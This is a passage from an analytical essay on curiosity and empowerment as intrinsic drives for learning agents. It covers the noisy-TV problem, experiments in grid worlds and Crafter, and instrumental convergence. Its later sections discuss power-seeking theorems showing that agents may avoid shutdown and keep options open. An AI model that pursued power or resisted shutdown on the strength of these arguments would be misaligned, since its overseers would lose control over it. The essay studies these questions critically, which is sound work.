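An agent that didn't know the second coin was fair, and began by treating every possible bias as equally likely, would gain 0.28 bits on average from the first toss and about 0.007 from the hundredth. So an agent that seeks information gain will look at random things, but it will lose interest once it has learned how random they are.

### The noisy television

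Television static is random, so no amount of watching makes the next frame predictable. An agent rewarded for prediction error should therefore keep watching it. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) traces both the problem and artificial curiosity to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's work in 1991. He first proposed rewarding agents for prediction error, then for learning progress, so that they would not get trapped by noise.

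*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) gives an example closer to the kitten, an agent watching leaves move. The agent can't predict every pixel, so its error stays high and it keeps watching, although the leaves don't affect it. The paper rejected learning progress as a remedy because nobody then knew a practical way to measure it. Instead, it trained the agent to infer its action from the situations before and after, and rewarded only errors in predicting the features that helped with this. Leaves that the agent can't affect don't help it infer its action, so the features should exclude them.

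*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested the problem in a simulated maze of nine rooms with a reward in the room farthest from the start. Agents given only this reward never found it, while agents also rewarded for prediction error typically learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and an action that let the agents switch it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training. The 2017 remedy did not prevent this because it filters out noise that the agent cannot affect, and here the agent caused the noise by changing the channel.

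The remote control in the maze gave endless surprise but almost no control over what came next. The prisoner's remote control had the opposite fault, because it gave plenty of empowerment but no surprise once the prisoner knew the channels.

Prediction error did much better in video games. Burda and colleagues trained agents on 48 Atari games without showing them the score, and the agents outscored a random player in 70 to 75 per cent of the games, depending on which features they predicted. They also learned to avoid dying, because death sent them back to the beginning, which they had seen many times. The researchers saw no fixation on noise in these games, so they had to build the television to test for it. They suggest that designers make games in which seeking novelty leads to progress. So although noise can easily mislead an agent that seeks prediction error, the signal may work well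 where such distractions are rare, as they might be in an animal's world.

Researchers have since found several ways to keep a curious agent from getting stuck on the television. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* has the agent estimate how much of its prediction error comes from noise it could never learn to predict. Measuring learning progress has also become practical. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) describes a method that compares the agent's current predictions with those of a slowly updated copy of its model, so that the agent prefers situations where it is improving. Another method, *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), learns how much error to expect and rewards the agent when the actual error differs.

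*Curiosity-Critic* also reports a direct test of the two signals from 1991. The world was a grid of 900 cells, each with its own pattern of 200 black or white pixels. In half the cells the pattern never changed, and in the other half it was random on every visit. After 35,000 steps, the agent that sought raw prediction error had an average error of 7.11 on the unchanging cells. Guessing halfway between black and white for every pixel would have scored 7.07, so the agent had learned essentially nothing about the cells it could have learned. The agent that sought improvement had an error of 2.94. The test world was small and built to contain the trap. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025), which proposes another way to reward learning progress, still calls reliable exploration around such noise an open problem.

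Lidayan and colleagues change how the bonus for exploring is given. In one of their experiments, an agent had 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward. The agent also received a bonus based on increases in the number of different levers it had tried. That number can't exceed 100, so the bonus eventually stops affecting the agent's choices. The agent tried more levers than it would have without the bonus, then settled on the one that gave a reward. Another agent, which received a bonus for the variety of its recent pulls, kept leaving the rewarding lever to try others. An agent could avoid the television in a similar way if its bonus depended on the best accuracy its world model had ever reached on a fixed set of situations, since watching static could not keep raising that record.

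None of these remedies takes into account whether the agent's knowledge is useful. If the television showed the telephone directory of a distant city, an agent seeking information gain or learning progress could watch for years and learn something every day. Lidayan and colleagues likewise point out that an agent may know more after watching television, but that the information has no value if it can't help the agent obtain more reward. Fixing this would require making the signal depend on the agent's goals, so it would no longer be the same drive for every agent.

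No single signal is best everywhere, either. Gruaz and colleagues simulated agents with different intrinsic rewards, including novelty, surprise, information gain and a version of empowerment, in many small artificial worlds. They scored each agent on how quickly it discovered every state, how accurate its world model became and how evenly it visited the states. With few exceptions, information gain was best for speed of discovery and model accuracy, and novelty was best for even visiting, but the results depended heavily on the kind of world. A combination of information gain and novelty came close to the best on all three measures and was also very good at collecting external rewards. These agents kept an exact count of everything they had seen, which no animal does. Still, the results suggest that a general drive for knowledge could work by combining only a couple of intrinsic rewards,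 and that species in different habitats might do best with different ones.

### Whether a calculating agent needs curiosity

An agent that could calculate the value of information exactly would need none of these signals. It would look behind the shed only when the expected benefit outweighed the drawbacks. It might seem curious because it would, for example, investigate surprises, which often reveal errors in its world model that could ruin a later plan. But it would want the knowledge only for the sake of the plan. Similarly, a robot sent to fetch coffee can avoid trucks without fearing death, simply because being crushed would stop it from fetching the coffee. An agent can therefore get the benefits of curiosity without being curious, so the usefulness of exploring is not enough to show that an intelligent agent will value discovery for its own sake.

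A forager that valued information only for its use in decisions would ignore anything that could no longer affect a choice. On the last day of its life, having already eaten, it would not turn its head to see whether a patch of food was good. People often do seek such information, for example by finishing a detective story to learn who did it. Gruaz and colleagues cite an experiment in which adults risked an electric shock to learn the secret of a magic trick. It is hard to see this as careful preparation for a later decision. But people may have learned to want knowledge because they found it usually useful, and no longer check each case.

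One reply is that curiosity emerges in particular agents in particular environments, and is neither a universal feature of minds nor an accident of human ones. The environment must be unpredictable enough that inborn habits are not sufficient, but stable enough that what an agent learns remains true for a while. The agent must be able to remember what it finds and act on it, so a plant would have little use for curiosity. It must also live long enough for its discoveries to make up for the time and effort of exploring. Under these conditions, an agent that learns from ordinary rewards may come to explore without a separate reward for exploring.

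Lidayan and colleagues trained neural networks on thousands of short games. Each game allowed ten pulls on two levers, one paying off 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, in random order. At first the networks switched levers too often, but they gradually learned to switch less, which makes sense because a lever that pays on the first pull already has a 90 per cent chance of being the better one. The networks learned this strategy for exploring from payouts alone, the only thing the training rewarded. Evolution could similarly have shaped how animals explore by changing how they learn, without adding curiosity to their reward function.

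On this view, changing the agent could also remove the need for curiosity. A kitten has to learn to pounce because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into it. A robot cat could start with such a copy and would only need to adjust to its new body. In a large group of robots that pooled their experience, each could act with complete conviction on a different theory of the world, and the group would learn from the failures. The group would explore a great deal without any single robot being curious.

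This is a good argument against assuming that every intelligent agent will be curious, but it is much weaker when applied to animals, which can't copy each other's brains or calculate the value of what they might find. An animal would also be slow to learn that discoveries are useful if it first had to make enough of them by chance, so a built-in reward would be most useful to a newborn. That reward could be general, such as one for learning progress, or specific, such as a liking for small moving things.

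## Whether curiosity follows from seeking control

If curiosity followed from seeking control, a newborn would need only one general drive. Cannell argues in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* that it does. An agent that has learned nothing yet can't predict what its own actions do, so it can't tell which situations would give it more control. Before it can steer toward anything, it has to learn how its body works and then how the world works. Better predictions generally make an agent better at steering, so an agent that seeks empowerment should also seek knowledge. Cannell concludes that curiosity is a means to empowerment, and that intelligent agents "first seek to be surprised, then to control, and finally to exploit."

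An untrained agent can't find the situations that would empower it. But an agent can need knowledge without having any tendency to look for it.

### What an untrained agent can compute

Suppose an agent on a grid can move forward, turn left or turn right, and treats every outcome of an untried action as equally likely. It can't predict an outcome any better by knowing which action it took, so it initially computes an empowerment of zero everywhere. Once it has tried all three actions where it started and seen three different results, it computes a one-step empowerment of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, for that spot, but still zero for places it has never visited. If it goes wherever its computed empowerment is highest, it will stay where it is, even though it needs to explore to learn what its actions do elsewhere.

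Seeking control gives an agent a reason to look for information only if the agent treats its own knowledge as part of its situation and predicts how that knowledge will grow. Suppose the combination to the safe with eight dial settings is on a slip of paper in a drawer. If the agent's model of the room already includes the combination, it gains nothing by reading the slip. If not, it has no control over the safe, but that alone doesn't send it to the drawer. It has a reason to open the drawer only if it predicts that it would then know the combination, and that knowing the combination would give it one bit of control.

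Cannell writes in his essay that an agent needs a realistic model of itself, in which its future actions come from a physical computation with limits. He adds that deriving curiosity automatically from empowerment also seems to require such a model. This is a demanding requirement for an agent that hasn't yet learned what its limbs do.

Even an agent that can predict its own learning may put it off. Suppose it looks two steps ahead and can adjust its second action to what it finds at the first. It can reliably open the safe by reading the slip and then setting the dial, or it can leave the safe closed. It therefore has one bit of control before reading the slip, and reading it wouldn't raise that figure. A measure that already counts what an agent could learn within its horizon gives the agent no reason to learn it now. The agent would have a reason to read the slip if its horizon were too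 short for both steps, or if the slip might disappear.

The curiosity that follows from this argument is also selective. An agent that learned the dates of the next hundred eclipses would predict the sky better, but it couldn't change the eclipses, so it would gain control only if it had some use for the dates. Cannell claims only that better prediction *generally* improves steering, which allows for such exceptions. But a young animal can't tell in advance which facts will be useless.

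In the discussion under the essay, Byrnes objected that people and animals do things out of curiosity long before they have any basis for knowing that this will increase their empowerment. Cannell's answers appear in Byrnes's later reply, *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety*. Cannell wrote that infants don't start out knowing how to control their own limbs but learn to through a powerful general mechanism. He listed prediction, value of information and the drive for options as the signals that drive this learning. He mostly agreed that curiosity is innate, and said it is closely connected to the drive for options but not the same thing.

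This concession means the derivation can't explain how a child becomes curious, because an infant with innate curiosity doesn't have to work out that knowledge will bring control. The derivation may still explain why evolution made animals curious, since animals that learned more could presumably do more. Byrnes doesn't dispute that version, but he objects to the idea that people are born wanting empowerment and discover during their lives that curiosity serves it.

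Seeking control may also follow from curiosity. In *Artificial Agency Program*, Csaky (2026) makes learning progress an agent's single core objective and expects control to follow. An agent that can no longer learn much from its current position, senses and limbs should try to extend its reach so that it can learn more. Csaky presents this as a hypothesis to test, and expects exceptions where an agent can predict something it can't control, or controls something that teaches it nothing. Learning to walk illustrates both directions, because walking gives a child new places to investigate, and wanting to investigate them is a reason to practise walking. If control and knowledge are about equally useful to each other, that usefulness can't show which came first.

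### Surprise against control

The two drives can also conflict. Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, describe a child with two new toys. One lights up whenever the child presses a button, so it soon stops being surprising. The other flickers at random, so the child can never control it.

The formula for empowerment subtracts H(S′|A), the uncertainty about the resulting state that remains once the agent has chosen its action. If the agent's model is right, this uncertainty equals the average surprise the agent will experience. An agent that seeks prediction error therefore tries to increase a quantity that lowers empowerment.

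Information gain complicates this, because learning removes only some surprise. Suppose a child has two toys, each with two buttons and a lamp. On the first, one button lights the lamp and the other does nothing, but the child doesn't know which is which. On the second, the lamp comes on half the time whichever button the child presses, and the child already knows this. The table gives the value of each signal for the next press, in bits, calculated from what the child knows.

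| | Prediction error | Information gain | Empowerment | Information gain plus empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working toy, before the first press | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Working toy, after the first press | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Flickering toy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Before the first press, prediction error is high for both the working toy and the flickering one, and empowerment is zero for both, so neither measure distinguishes them. This also shows why an untrained agent that seeks only empowerment does so badly. It avoids all uncertainty, including the kind that a single press would remove.

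Information gain is higher for the working toy from the start, but drops to zero once the child knows which button works. Empowerment then rises from zero to one bit. The sum of the two is higher for the working toy throughout, so an agent that sought a higher sum would learn how the toy worked and then keep it within reach.

### Sequences, opponents and single objectives

Cannell's order of surprise, control and exploitation suggests that the two drives could take turns. The agent would explore until it had a good world model, then use the model to find the situations where it has the most control. It would need a way to decide when to switch. With information gain, the reward for exploring fades as the agent learns, so no separate rule for switching is necessary. With raw prediction error, the reward may never fade, as the noisy television showed. A single switch would also come too early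 for a child who has just learned to walk, because every new ability opens up places that the child's world model doesn't cover. The agent would have to switch back and forth, and its reward signals would have to determine when.

Another method, which Cannell describes, is adversarial surprise, published in 2021. It divides the agent into an explorer, which tries to surprise a controller, and the controller, which acts to make its surroundings less surprising. If the two take turns in the same body, the explorer might walk into an unfamiliar room, and the controller would then have to make what happens there predictable, perhaps by shutting a door or learning which switch stops a fan. Once the controller can deal with that room, the explorer has to find a harder one. This contest keeps the agent exploring and learning control without a timetable. It also partly protects the agent from the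 television, provided that the controller can turn the television off. If nothing can stop the noise, the explorer can keep winning by going back to it.

The most ambitious proposals put both drives into one objective. Active inference, a family of such proposals from neuroscience, treats perception and action as two ways to reduce the mismatch between an agent's beliefs and the world. The agent can revise its beliefs to fit the world or act to make the world fit its beliefs. Someone who expects to be warm and feels cold, for example, can revise the expectation or put on a coat. It seems that such an agent should shut itself in a dark, quiet room where nothing unexpected happens, so the details of the objective matter a great deal.

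Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, write the quantity that the agent minimises, called free energy, in a form that makes the connection to control visible:

F ≈ prediction error − E[ln q(a|h) − ln p(a)].

Here a is a sequence of actions and h is what follows. The probability p(a) is how likely the actions were beforehand, and q(a|h) is the probability a learned model assigns to them given h. The expression in brackets is the kind of lower bound on empowerment that researchers use in large worlds. Reducing F therefore means predicting better, raising the bound, or both. A dark room gives low prediction error but also a low bound, because the same thing follows every action there.

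The formula doesn't remove the untrained agent's difficulty, though. Before the first press, the working toy has one bit of prediction error and no empowerment, like the flickering toy, so F is the same for both. To prefer the working toy, the agent must predict that pressing a button will improve its beliefs. Versions of active inference meant for planning do include what the agent expects to learn. But their designers put that curiosity term into the single objective, so curiosity hasn't emerged from the pursuit of control.

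### A proof about ideal agents

The title of Hayashi and Takahashi's paper suggests a stronger result, that any sufficiently intelligent agent will seek empowerment. The agent in question is AIXI, a mathematical ideal that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed and that no computer could run. AIXI considers every computable world that fits its experience, weights each by its probability, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Self-AIXI, which other researchers proposed in 2023, replaces this exhaustive planning with learning. It predicts its own future actions from its past behaviour and estimates how much reward they will bring.

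Hayashi and Takahashi add a penalty to Self-AIXI for the distance between its predictions of its own actions and the actions of the policy that would earn the most reward. They then write the agent's variational empowerment, meaning its lower bound on empowerment, as

variational empowerment = empowerment − distance from the reward-optimal policy.

As the agent learns, the distance between its policy and the optimal policy shrinks to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that the agent has maximised its variational empowerment, and that AIXI, which it comes to resemble, also maximises its own.

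The gap between the bound and the true value shrinks here. Closing it makes an estimate of control accurate, but doesn't give the agent more control. Suppose all the reward in some world comes from sitting in a cell where nothing the agent does makes any difference. An ideal agent learns to sit there and predicts its own behaviour perfectly, so the gap closes, but its empowerment and variational empowerment are both zero. To conclude that the agent will seek control, one needs the further claim that control usually helps to earn reward. Hayashi and Takahashi make that claim, but it doesn't follow from the equation.

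The equation itself relies on a questionable substitution. In the usual bound, q estimates past actions from their results. Hayashi and Takahashi replace it with the agent's prediction of what it will do next. This is a different ability, because an agent can predict its own actions very well and still have no effect on anything.

The original Self-AIXI also lacks the penalty, and the modified agent needs to know how far it is from an optimal policy it has not yet found. The earlier proof showed that Self-AIXI's expected reward approaches the best possible, but two policies can earn the same reward with different actions, so the distance between them may not shrink to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi call their results primarily conceptual. They ran no experiments, and they assume that the true world is among those the agent considers, that computing power and memory are unlimited, and that the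 agent can approximate empowerment.

AIXI would certainly explore, but only for the sake of reward, and this requires no drive for control at all.

### Lava and ice

Mantiuk and colleagues tested empowerment and curiosity on agents that had to learn their worlds. They built a grid with walls, lava that killed the agent, and ice that could make it slip in an unpredictable direction. The agent started in an upper corner and had to get past a bottleneck of walls and lava. A larger area lay beyond the bottleneck, and the agent could reach it by a short route across the ice or a longer route over solid ground. The agent received no reward from the environment.

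Mantiuk and colleagues ran the simpler of their two agents for five rounds of 10,000 steps with each drive. This agent knew its position and the direction it faced, and learned how its actions worked by counting their results. When it sought only empowerment, calculated one step ahead, it stayed where it started, never died and discovered almost nothing. This fits the earlier calculation, since with three actions empowerment could not exceed 1.58 bits anywhere, and the agent could get that much without leaving.

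The agent that sought information gain explored most thoroughly, but it often died. It could learn what happened on solid ground in one visit, but the ice took many because each slip revealed only one of several possible results. So the agent kept returning to the ice and sliding into the lava. When Mantiuk and colleagues added the two rewards, the agent explored most of the grid but avoided the ice once it had learned that it couldn't control its movements there. It found more new places per death than with either reward alone.

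This is good evidence that the drives complement each other, but it counts against the idea that one produces the other. The empowerment agent needed to learn but made no attempt to. However, it had no model of how its own knowledge would grow, so although the ordinary version of Cannell's argument failed, the experiment didn't test the version that includes such a model.

The other agent used Dreamer, a system that learns its own summary of the world from images and predicts how that summary will change. With empowerment alone, this agent explored the whole room where it started but never got through the bottleneck. This somewhat supports Cannell's reply about infants, since the agent started with no control and extended it a little way outward. Combining the drives helped this agent less than it helped the simpler one.

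Mantiuk and colleagues then trained Dreamer agents in worlds that were either safe or dangerous and either predictable or random, before giving them new layouts with ordinary rewards. Agents trained on novelty or information gain did best in predictable worlds, while those trained on empowerment did better in random ones. Combining drives generally worked as well as or better than using any single drive. The agents' behaviour during training helps explain why the best drive depended on predictability. The empowerment agent settled in open areas far from walls and lava in predictable worlds, but kept moving in random ones, where staying put could reduce its control.

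Some of the behavior that seemed to come from a drive came from the way the researchers approximated it. The novelty agent counted how often it had encountered each summary of a situation. Its summaries kept changing slightly as Dreamer learned, so familiar places kept seeming new and it hardly explored. The information-gain agent kept watching walls that moved at random, which true information gain should eventually stop rewarding. But Mantiuk and colleagues had to use a formula that Dreamer could compute, which compared what the agent expected to see with what it saw. A wall that moves at random will always produce a difference, even when the agent has nothing left to learn about it. The researchers also calculated the Dreamer agent's "empowerment" using random actions, without searching for the best distribution of actions, as the definition requires.

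### Shelters and tools in Crafter

A grid of lava and ice has few things to control. In *Scaling Empowered Agents*, Ji, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a much more complex environment, Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game in which the player gathers materials, makes tools, eats, drinks and fights monsters. Their agent received no reward from the game and no model of its rules.

The method grew out of earlier work on skill discovery. From about 2016, researchers trained agents to behave differently according to a random label, and rewarded them when a second network could guess the label from what happened. Simulated bodies learned to run, hop and flip. Each label came to stand for a skill, and an agent with many distinguishable skills had a lot of control. But these agents usually learned their skills from one starting point, and had no reason to go anywhere that would let them do more.

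Ji and colleagues used the skills to estimate empowerment. In each episode, a policy that seeks empowerment plays the first 100 steps. The program then draws a label at random, and a separate skill policy plays up to 900 steps according to that label. A classifier learns to guess the label from the situation at the handover and a later situation. Good guesses mean that the agent had many options at the handover. The average over eight random skills gives a rough lower bound on empowerment, which becomes the reward for the first policy. The first policy therefore learns to reach situations where the agent can do more, while the rest of the system learns what the agent can do from a given situation.

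The game has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood and making a pickaxe. After at least a billion steps of play, the agents consistently unlocked seven or eight per episode, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier agents that explored without rewards from the game. They gathered wood and saplings, built a crafting table and used it to make tools. They also fought or dodged zombies and skeletons. Early in training, some agents surrounded themselves with plants and crafting tables when enemies appeared at night, which Ji and colleagues describe as building a house.

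The drive clearly contributed something, since agents that Ji and colleagues rewarded only for staying alive learned to survive but not to do the more complex crafting. Estimated empowerment also rose during training, along with the number of achievements.

But the researchers had decided what would count as a different outcome. In Crafter, the classifier's only information about the outcome was the agent's inventory, a list of 12 numbers. Ji and colleagues left out health, hunger and thirst because an agent could otherwise gain empowerment by learning to injure itself by chosen amounts. This was sensible engineering, but it meant that the agent could gain empowerment only by changing what it carried. In a game where most progress involves collecting or using materials, such an agent will almost inevitably gather and craft. Even the houses may be a by-product of this, because placing a plant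 or a table uses up materials. A skill that uses up the inventory in a distinctive way would leave objects around the agent whether or not they protected it. The pictures of houses come from selected episodes, so they don't show how often the agents built them or how much they helped.

In two tasks, a simulated four-legged robot behaved differently around a ball depending on which measurements the researchers counted. When they counted every measurement of the robot and the ball, the robot walked to the middle of the arena, where it had room to move in every direction. When they counted only the ball's position, the robot went to the ball and used its skills to kick it in different directions. The body, arena and algorithm were the same in both tasks, so the researchers' choice of measurements explains why the robot went to the ball.

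Much of the exploration also came from the approximation. The Crafter agent began training by acting entirely at random, and the proportion of random actions fell only gradually. Ji and colleagues also used two versions of the reward for skills. One compares how well the outcome fits the chosen label with how well it fits other labels, as the bound on empowerment requires. The other omits this comparison and rewards the agent for moving far from where it started, as measured in the classifier's representation of the game. Training used the second version for the first 30 per cent, then shifted gradually to the first.

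Agents that used the proper comparison from the start unlocked far fewer achievements. Agents that never used it unlocked the most, more than nine per episode, but their scores no longer estimated a lower bound on empowerment. These results roughly fit Cannell's order of exploration first and control afterwards, except that the exploration came from a schedule people had set and not from the pursuit of control.

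A high estimate of empowerment didn't guarantee interesting behaviour either. In the robot task where every measurement counted, a more flexible classifier gave higher estimates but worse behaviour, because it could identify skills from tiny differences in the robot's movements. Ji and colleagues had to add noise to the classifier's input so that only larger effects would count. An animal's senses might have a similar effect, since they can't detect every slight difference, but that limit would come from the animal's body rather than its drive.

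At one action a second, a billion steps would take about 32 years without a break. The agents also practiced in a way no animal can. To measure control in Crafter, the program copied the situation at the handover and tried new skills from the copy, so the classifier could compare what followed from the same starting point. A kitten can't return to the moment before it pounced and try something else, so it would have to make the comparison in a world model, which a newborn lacks.

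## Whether more options serve any goal

The case for empowerment as a general drive rests on the claim that an agent will do better at almost any goal if it has more options.

This is a form of instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals will seek many of the same means, such as resources and survival. For example, a botanist and a smuggler crossing the same desert have different goals, but both want water and a healthy camel. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro proposed an early version of the claim for AI in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated it as a general thesis in 2012.

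### The convergence argument

The argument in *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* has three premises:

1. An agent's most important goals are distant, or it doesn't yet know what they will be.
2. Most goals are easier to achieve from a situation with more options.
3. A patient agent cares mainly about what it can achieve later, not about reward along the way.

If all three are true, a patient agent can seek options now and do about as well as if it had planned for its real goal.

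Planning for a goal can be hard because the goal is distant, as when a chess player knows that the goal is checkmate but can't work out which opening leads there. It can also be hard because the goal is unknown, as when a child doesn't know which career it will want. Cannell's argument covers both cases. He points out that people's values change over time, so anyone who allows for this has to consider a very wide range of things they might come to want. He thinks that seeking empowerment is equivalent to seeking the best average result over that range, at least for a large class of values.

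In the discussion under the essay, he also put the claim in symbols:

lim(β→1) f(Σ βᵗ P(wₜ)) ≈ f(Σ βᵗ V(wₜ)).

Here wₜ is the state of the world at time t, V is how much the agent values that state, and P is how much power the agent has in it. The planning function f picks the course of events with the highest total. The discount factor β measures patience. At 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for 35 per cent of an immediate one, and at 0.99 it counts for 90 per cent. The formula means that as β approaches 1, planning for power leads to the same course of events as planning for what the agent values. Cannell also gave a version for an agent that samples possible futures according to how likely and how valuable they are. He added that the claim holds only for some values, and clearly fails for an agent that wants to die.

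It can't hold for an agent's whole life, either. Suppose two travellers reach a crossroads. One wants to settle in a town to the north and the other in a town to the south, and the two towns offer equally many options. P is the same for both, so planning for P can't send them in different directions. But both needed to reach the crossroads, and money and a working cart would help either of them. Cannell seems to accept this, since he writes that the plans of different agents look similar at first and diverge later.

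The more patient an agent is, the less the early steps it shares with agents that have other goals matter in themselves. With β at 0.99, the first hundred steps carry 63 per cent of the total weight, but with β at 0.9999 they carry only 1 per cent. A very patient agent will therefore spend a hundred steps preparing, as the argument requires, but almost everything it values comes later, when agents with different goals are doing different things.

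Cannell attributes his formula to theorems about convergence. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves the best-known theorems of this kind, but they are about a different quantity from the one in his formula.

### What ten options are worth

Suppose an agent has K options. Each option's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and knowing one value reveals nothing about the others. If the agent learns all the values before choosing, it takes the best option. The chance that all K values are below some number x is xᴷ, so the best option is worth K/(K+1) on average. If the agent never learns the values, its choice is worth 0.5 on average, however many options it has.

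| Number of options | Average result if the agent learns the values first | Average result if it never learns them | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 3.32 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 6.64 |

More options therefore help only if the agent will learn something about them before it has to choose, and information helps only if the agent has more than one option. This is a good reason for Cannell to include value of information alongside empowerment in his proposal.

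The table also shows that bits are a poor measure of the value of options. Going from one option to ten adds 3.32 bits and raises the average result by 0.41. Going from ten to a hundred adds another 3.32 bits but raises the average result by only 0.08. An agent willing to give up the same amount for every bit would give up far too much for the later ones.

The benefit of having more options also depends on how independent their values are. Ten roads to ten towns are worth more than one road, but ten roads to the same town are worth little more than one unless some might be blocked. If all ten options always had the same value, the best of them would be worth 0.5 on average, the same as a single option.

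Learning what the options are worth may also take effort. If examining each option reduces the agent's payoff by 0.02 and it has to examine them all, it does best with six options. Its net payoff is then 0.74, compared with 0.71 for ten options and less than zero for fifty. A summary of the 2008 essay *Harmful Options* makes a similar point about people, who are likely to be happier choosing one dessert from a menu of two than from a menu of fourteen. It attributes this to regret: losses hurt more than equal gains please, so people dwell on the ways in which the desserts they passed up were better. An ideal agent could avoid both problems by ignoring most of the options.

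### Keeping a choice open

Economists reached a similar conclusion by studying irreversible decisions. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop land when people would later learn more about the benefits of preserving it. They showed that someone who compares only average benefits will develop too readily, because preserving the land has the extra benefit of keeping a choice open, which is called option value.

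Suppose a dam in a valley would be worth 6. If the valley stays wild, it will be worth either 10 or nothing, with equal probability, and a survey next year will settle which. Someone who decides today should build the dam, since 6 is more than the wild valley's average of 5. But someone who waits for the survey can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. Keeping the choice open is therefore worth 2, and waiting is better if the delay costs less than that. Waiting would gain nothing without a survey, or if the owners could remove the dam at no cost, because they could then build it today and still choose next year.

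David Kreps, another economist, studied people who are uncertain about their own future tastes. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"* (1979), he considered someone who chooses a menu today and a dish from it later. If she already knows that she will want fish, a menu of fish and meat is no better for her than one of fish alone. If she isn't sure, she may prefer the longer menu to either dish alone. Kreps proved that, under certain conditions, such a person chooses as if the value of a menu were

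Σ over possible tastes of (the best dish on the menu for that taste).

One of his conditions is that adding dishes to a menu never makes it worse. The other is that if a dish adds nothing to a menu, it still adds nothing after other dishes are added.

This gives a precise meaning to the advice to keep options open, but the number of options doesn't measure their value. A second fish dish that is worse than the first for every taste makes the menu longer but no more valuable. To value a menu correctly, the diner needs some idea of what she might later want.

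### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner and colleagues' measure of power has the same form as Kreps's formula, with goals in place of tastes and courses of action in place of dishes. They define it as

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

R is a reward function that scores each state. V*(s) is the total reward an ideal agent would collect from state s onward, with later rewards discounted by γ, which, like β, measures patience. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can't affect. E averages over many possible reward functions, and the fraction at the front converts the total into a reward per step.

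If every state's reward is an independent number between 0 and 1, POWER takes the values in the table. An agent that has shut down for good can only stay in one state, so its POWER is 1/2. If it can stay where it is or move to a second state and remain there, its POWER is 2/3. If it can visit the second state but must come straight back, it can be there at most every other step, even when that state is better, so its POWER falls from 2/3 towards 7/12 as it becomes more patient.

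The theorems concern which actions are best under most reward functions. Suppose an agent at a fork can go left or right, and the right side contains an exact copy of everything on the left, along with some further options. If left is better under some reward function, swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their copies gives a reward function under which right is better. The reverse doesn't always work, because some of the options on the right have no counterpart on the left. So right is better under at least as many reward functions as left is. Turner and colleagues prove versions of this for many worlds in which the agent can be shut down or destroyed. In these worlds, staying alive and keeping a range of options available is best under most reward functions.

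"Most" here means most ways of distributing rewards among the states, so a particular agent may be an exception. Turner and colleagues point out that if the only possible goal is to be shut down, the shut-down state has the highest POWER. An animal's goals aren't assigned at random, so the theorems can't show that they are among the majority. The theorems also concern agents that already pursue their goals perfectly. Turner and colleagues leave extending the results to agents that learn for later work.

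They prove nothing about channel capacity, the quantity that defines empowerment. When an agent can reliably reach K states and stay in any of them, its empowerment is log₂ K. If the states' values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and the agent knows them, it can expect a value of K/(K+1) from the best state. Both measures rise with K, so they agree on which situation is better. They can disagree when actions are unreliable. Suppose an agent can try to go left or right at either of two places. At the first, it ends up on the opposite side one time in ten. At the second, it never ends up on the wrong side, but it falls into a pit four times in ten. Empowerment is 0.53 bits at the first place and 0.60 at the second, so an agent that seeks empowerment prefers the second. But if the values of the left side, the right side and the pit are known and distributed as before, the agent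 can expect 0.63 at the first place and only 0.60 at the second.

Averaging over goals doesn't solve the problem of the prisoner with the remote control either. If each of the 100 channels counts as a separate state with its own random reward, the prisoner's POWER is at least 0.99 out of a possible 1. The cell scores lower only if the average is taken over a set of goals in which channels rarely matter.

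Another of Turner and colleagues' results bears on the premise about patience. If an agent can always move between two states in one step, in either direction, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ when rewards lie between 0 and 1. On a walled grid, an agent can walk from a corner to open floor in four steps, so the difference is at most 4(1 − γ), or 0.004 if γ is 0.999. The agent's two-step empowerment is 1.12 bits lower in the corner than on open floor, however patient it is. A very patient agent therefore has almost no reason to leave the corner merely to have more options nearby. It has much more reason to avoid anything it can't undo, such as falling into lava. In the limit that Cannell describes, keeping options open mostly means avoiding irreversible losses, which is a narrower aim than seeking control everywhere.

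### From control to success

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect empowerment with a different measure of success, the individual power that Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham proposed. For each goal on a list, it asks how likely a person would be to achieve it if they tried, and it combines the answers into one score. To link this with empowerment, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about the person's goal by watching what happens. They prove that

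floor from individual power ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from the person's actual actions ≤ empowerment.

If a person can reliably achieve whichever goal they pursue, an observer can usually tell the goal from the outcome. High individual power therefore guarantees that the outcome reveals some minimum amount of information about the goal, provided that the goals are equally likely and no outcome satisfies two of them. The goal can affect the outcome only through the person's actions, so the outcome can't reveal more about the goal than those actions pass on. Empowerment is the most information that any way of acting could pass on, so it is an upper limit on how much the outcome reveals about the goal.

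If an agent can achieve any of four such goals with certainty, goal revelation is 2 bits and empowerment must be at least 2 bits. An agent with very little empowerment therefore can't have a wide choice of achievable goals. The chain supports only this part of the convergence argument. High empowerment doesn't guarantee that the agent can achieve anything it wants.

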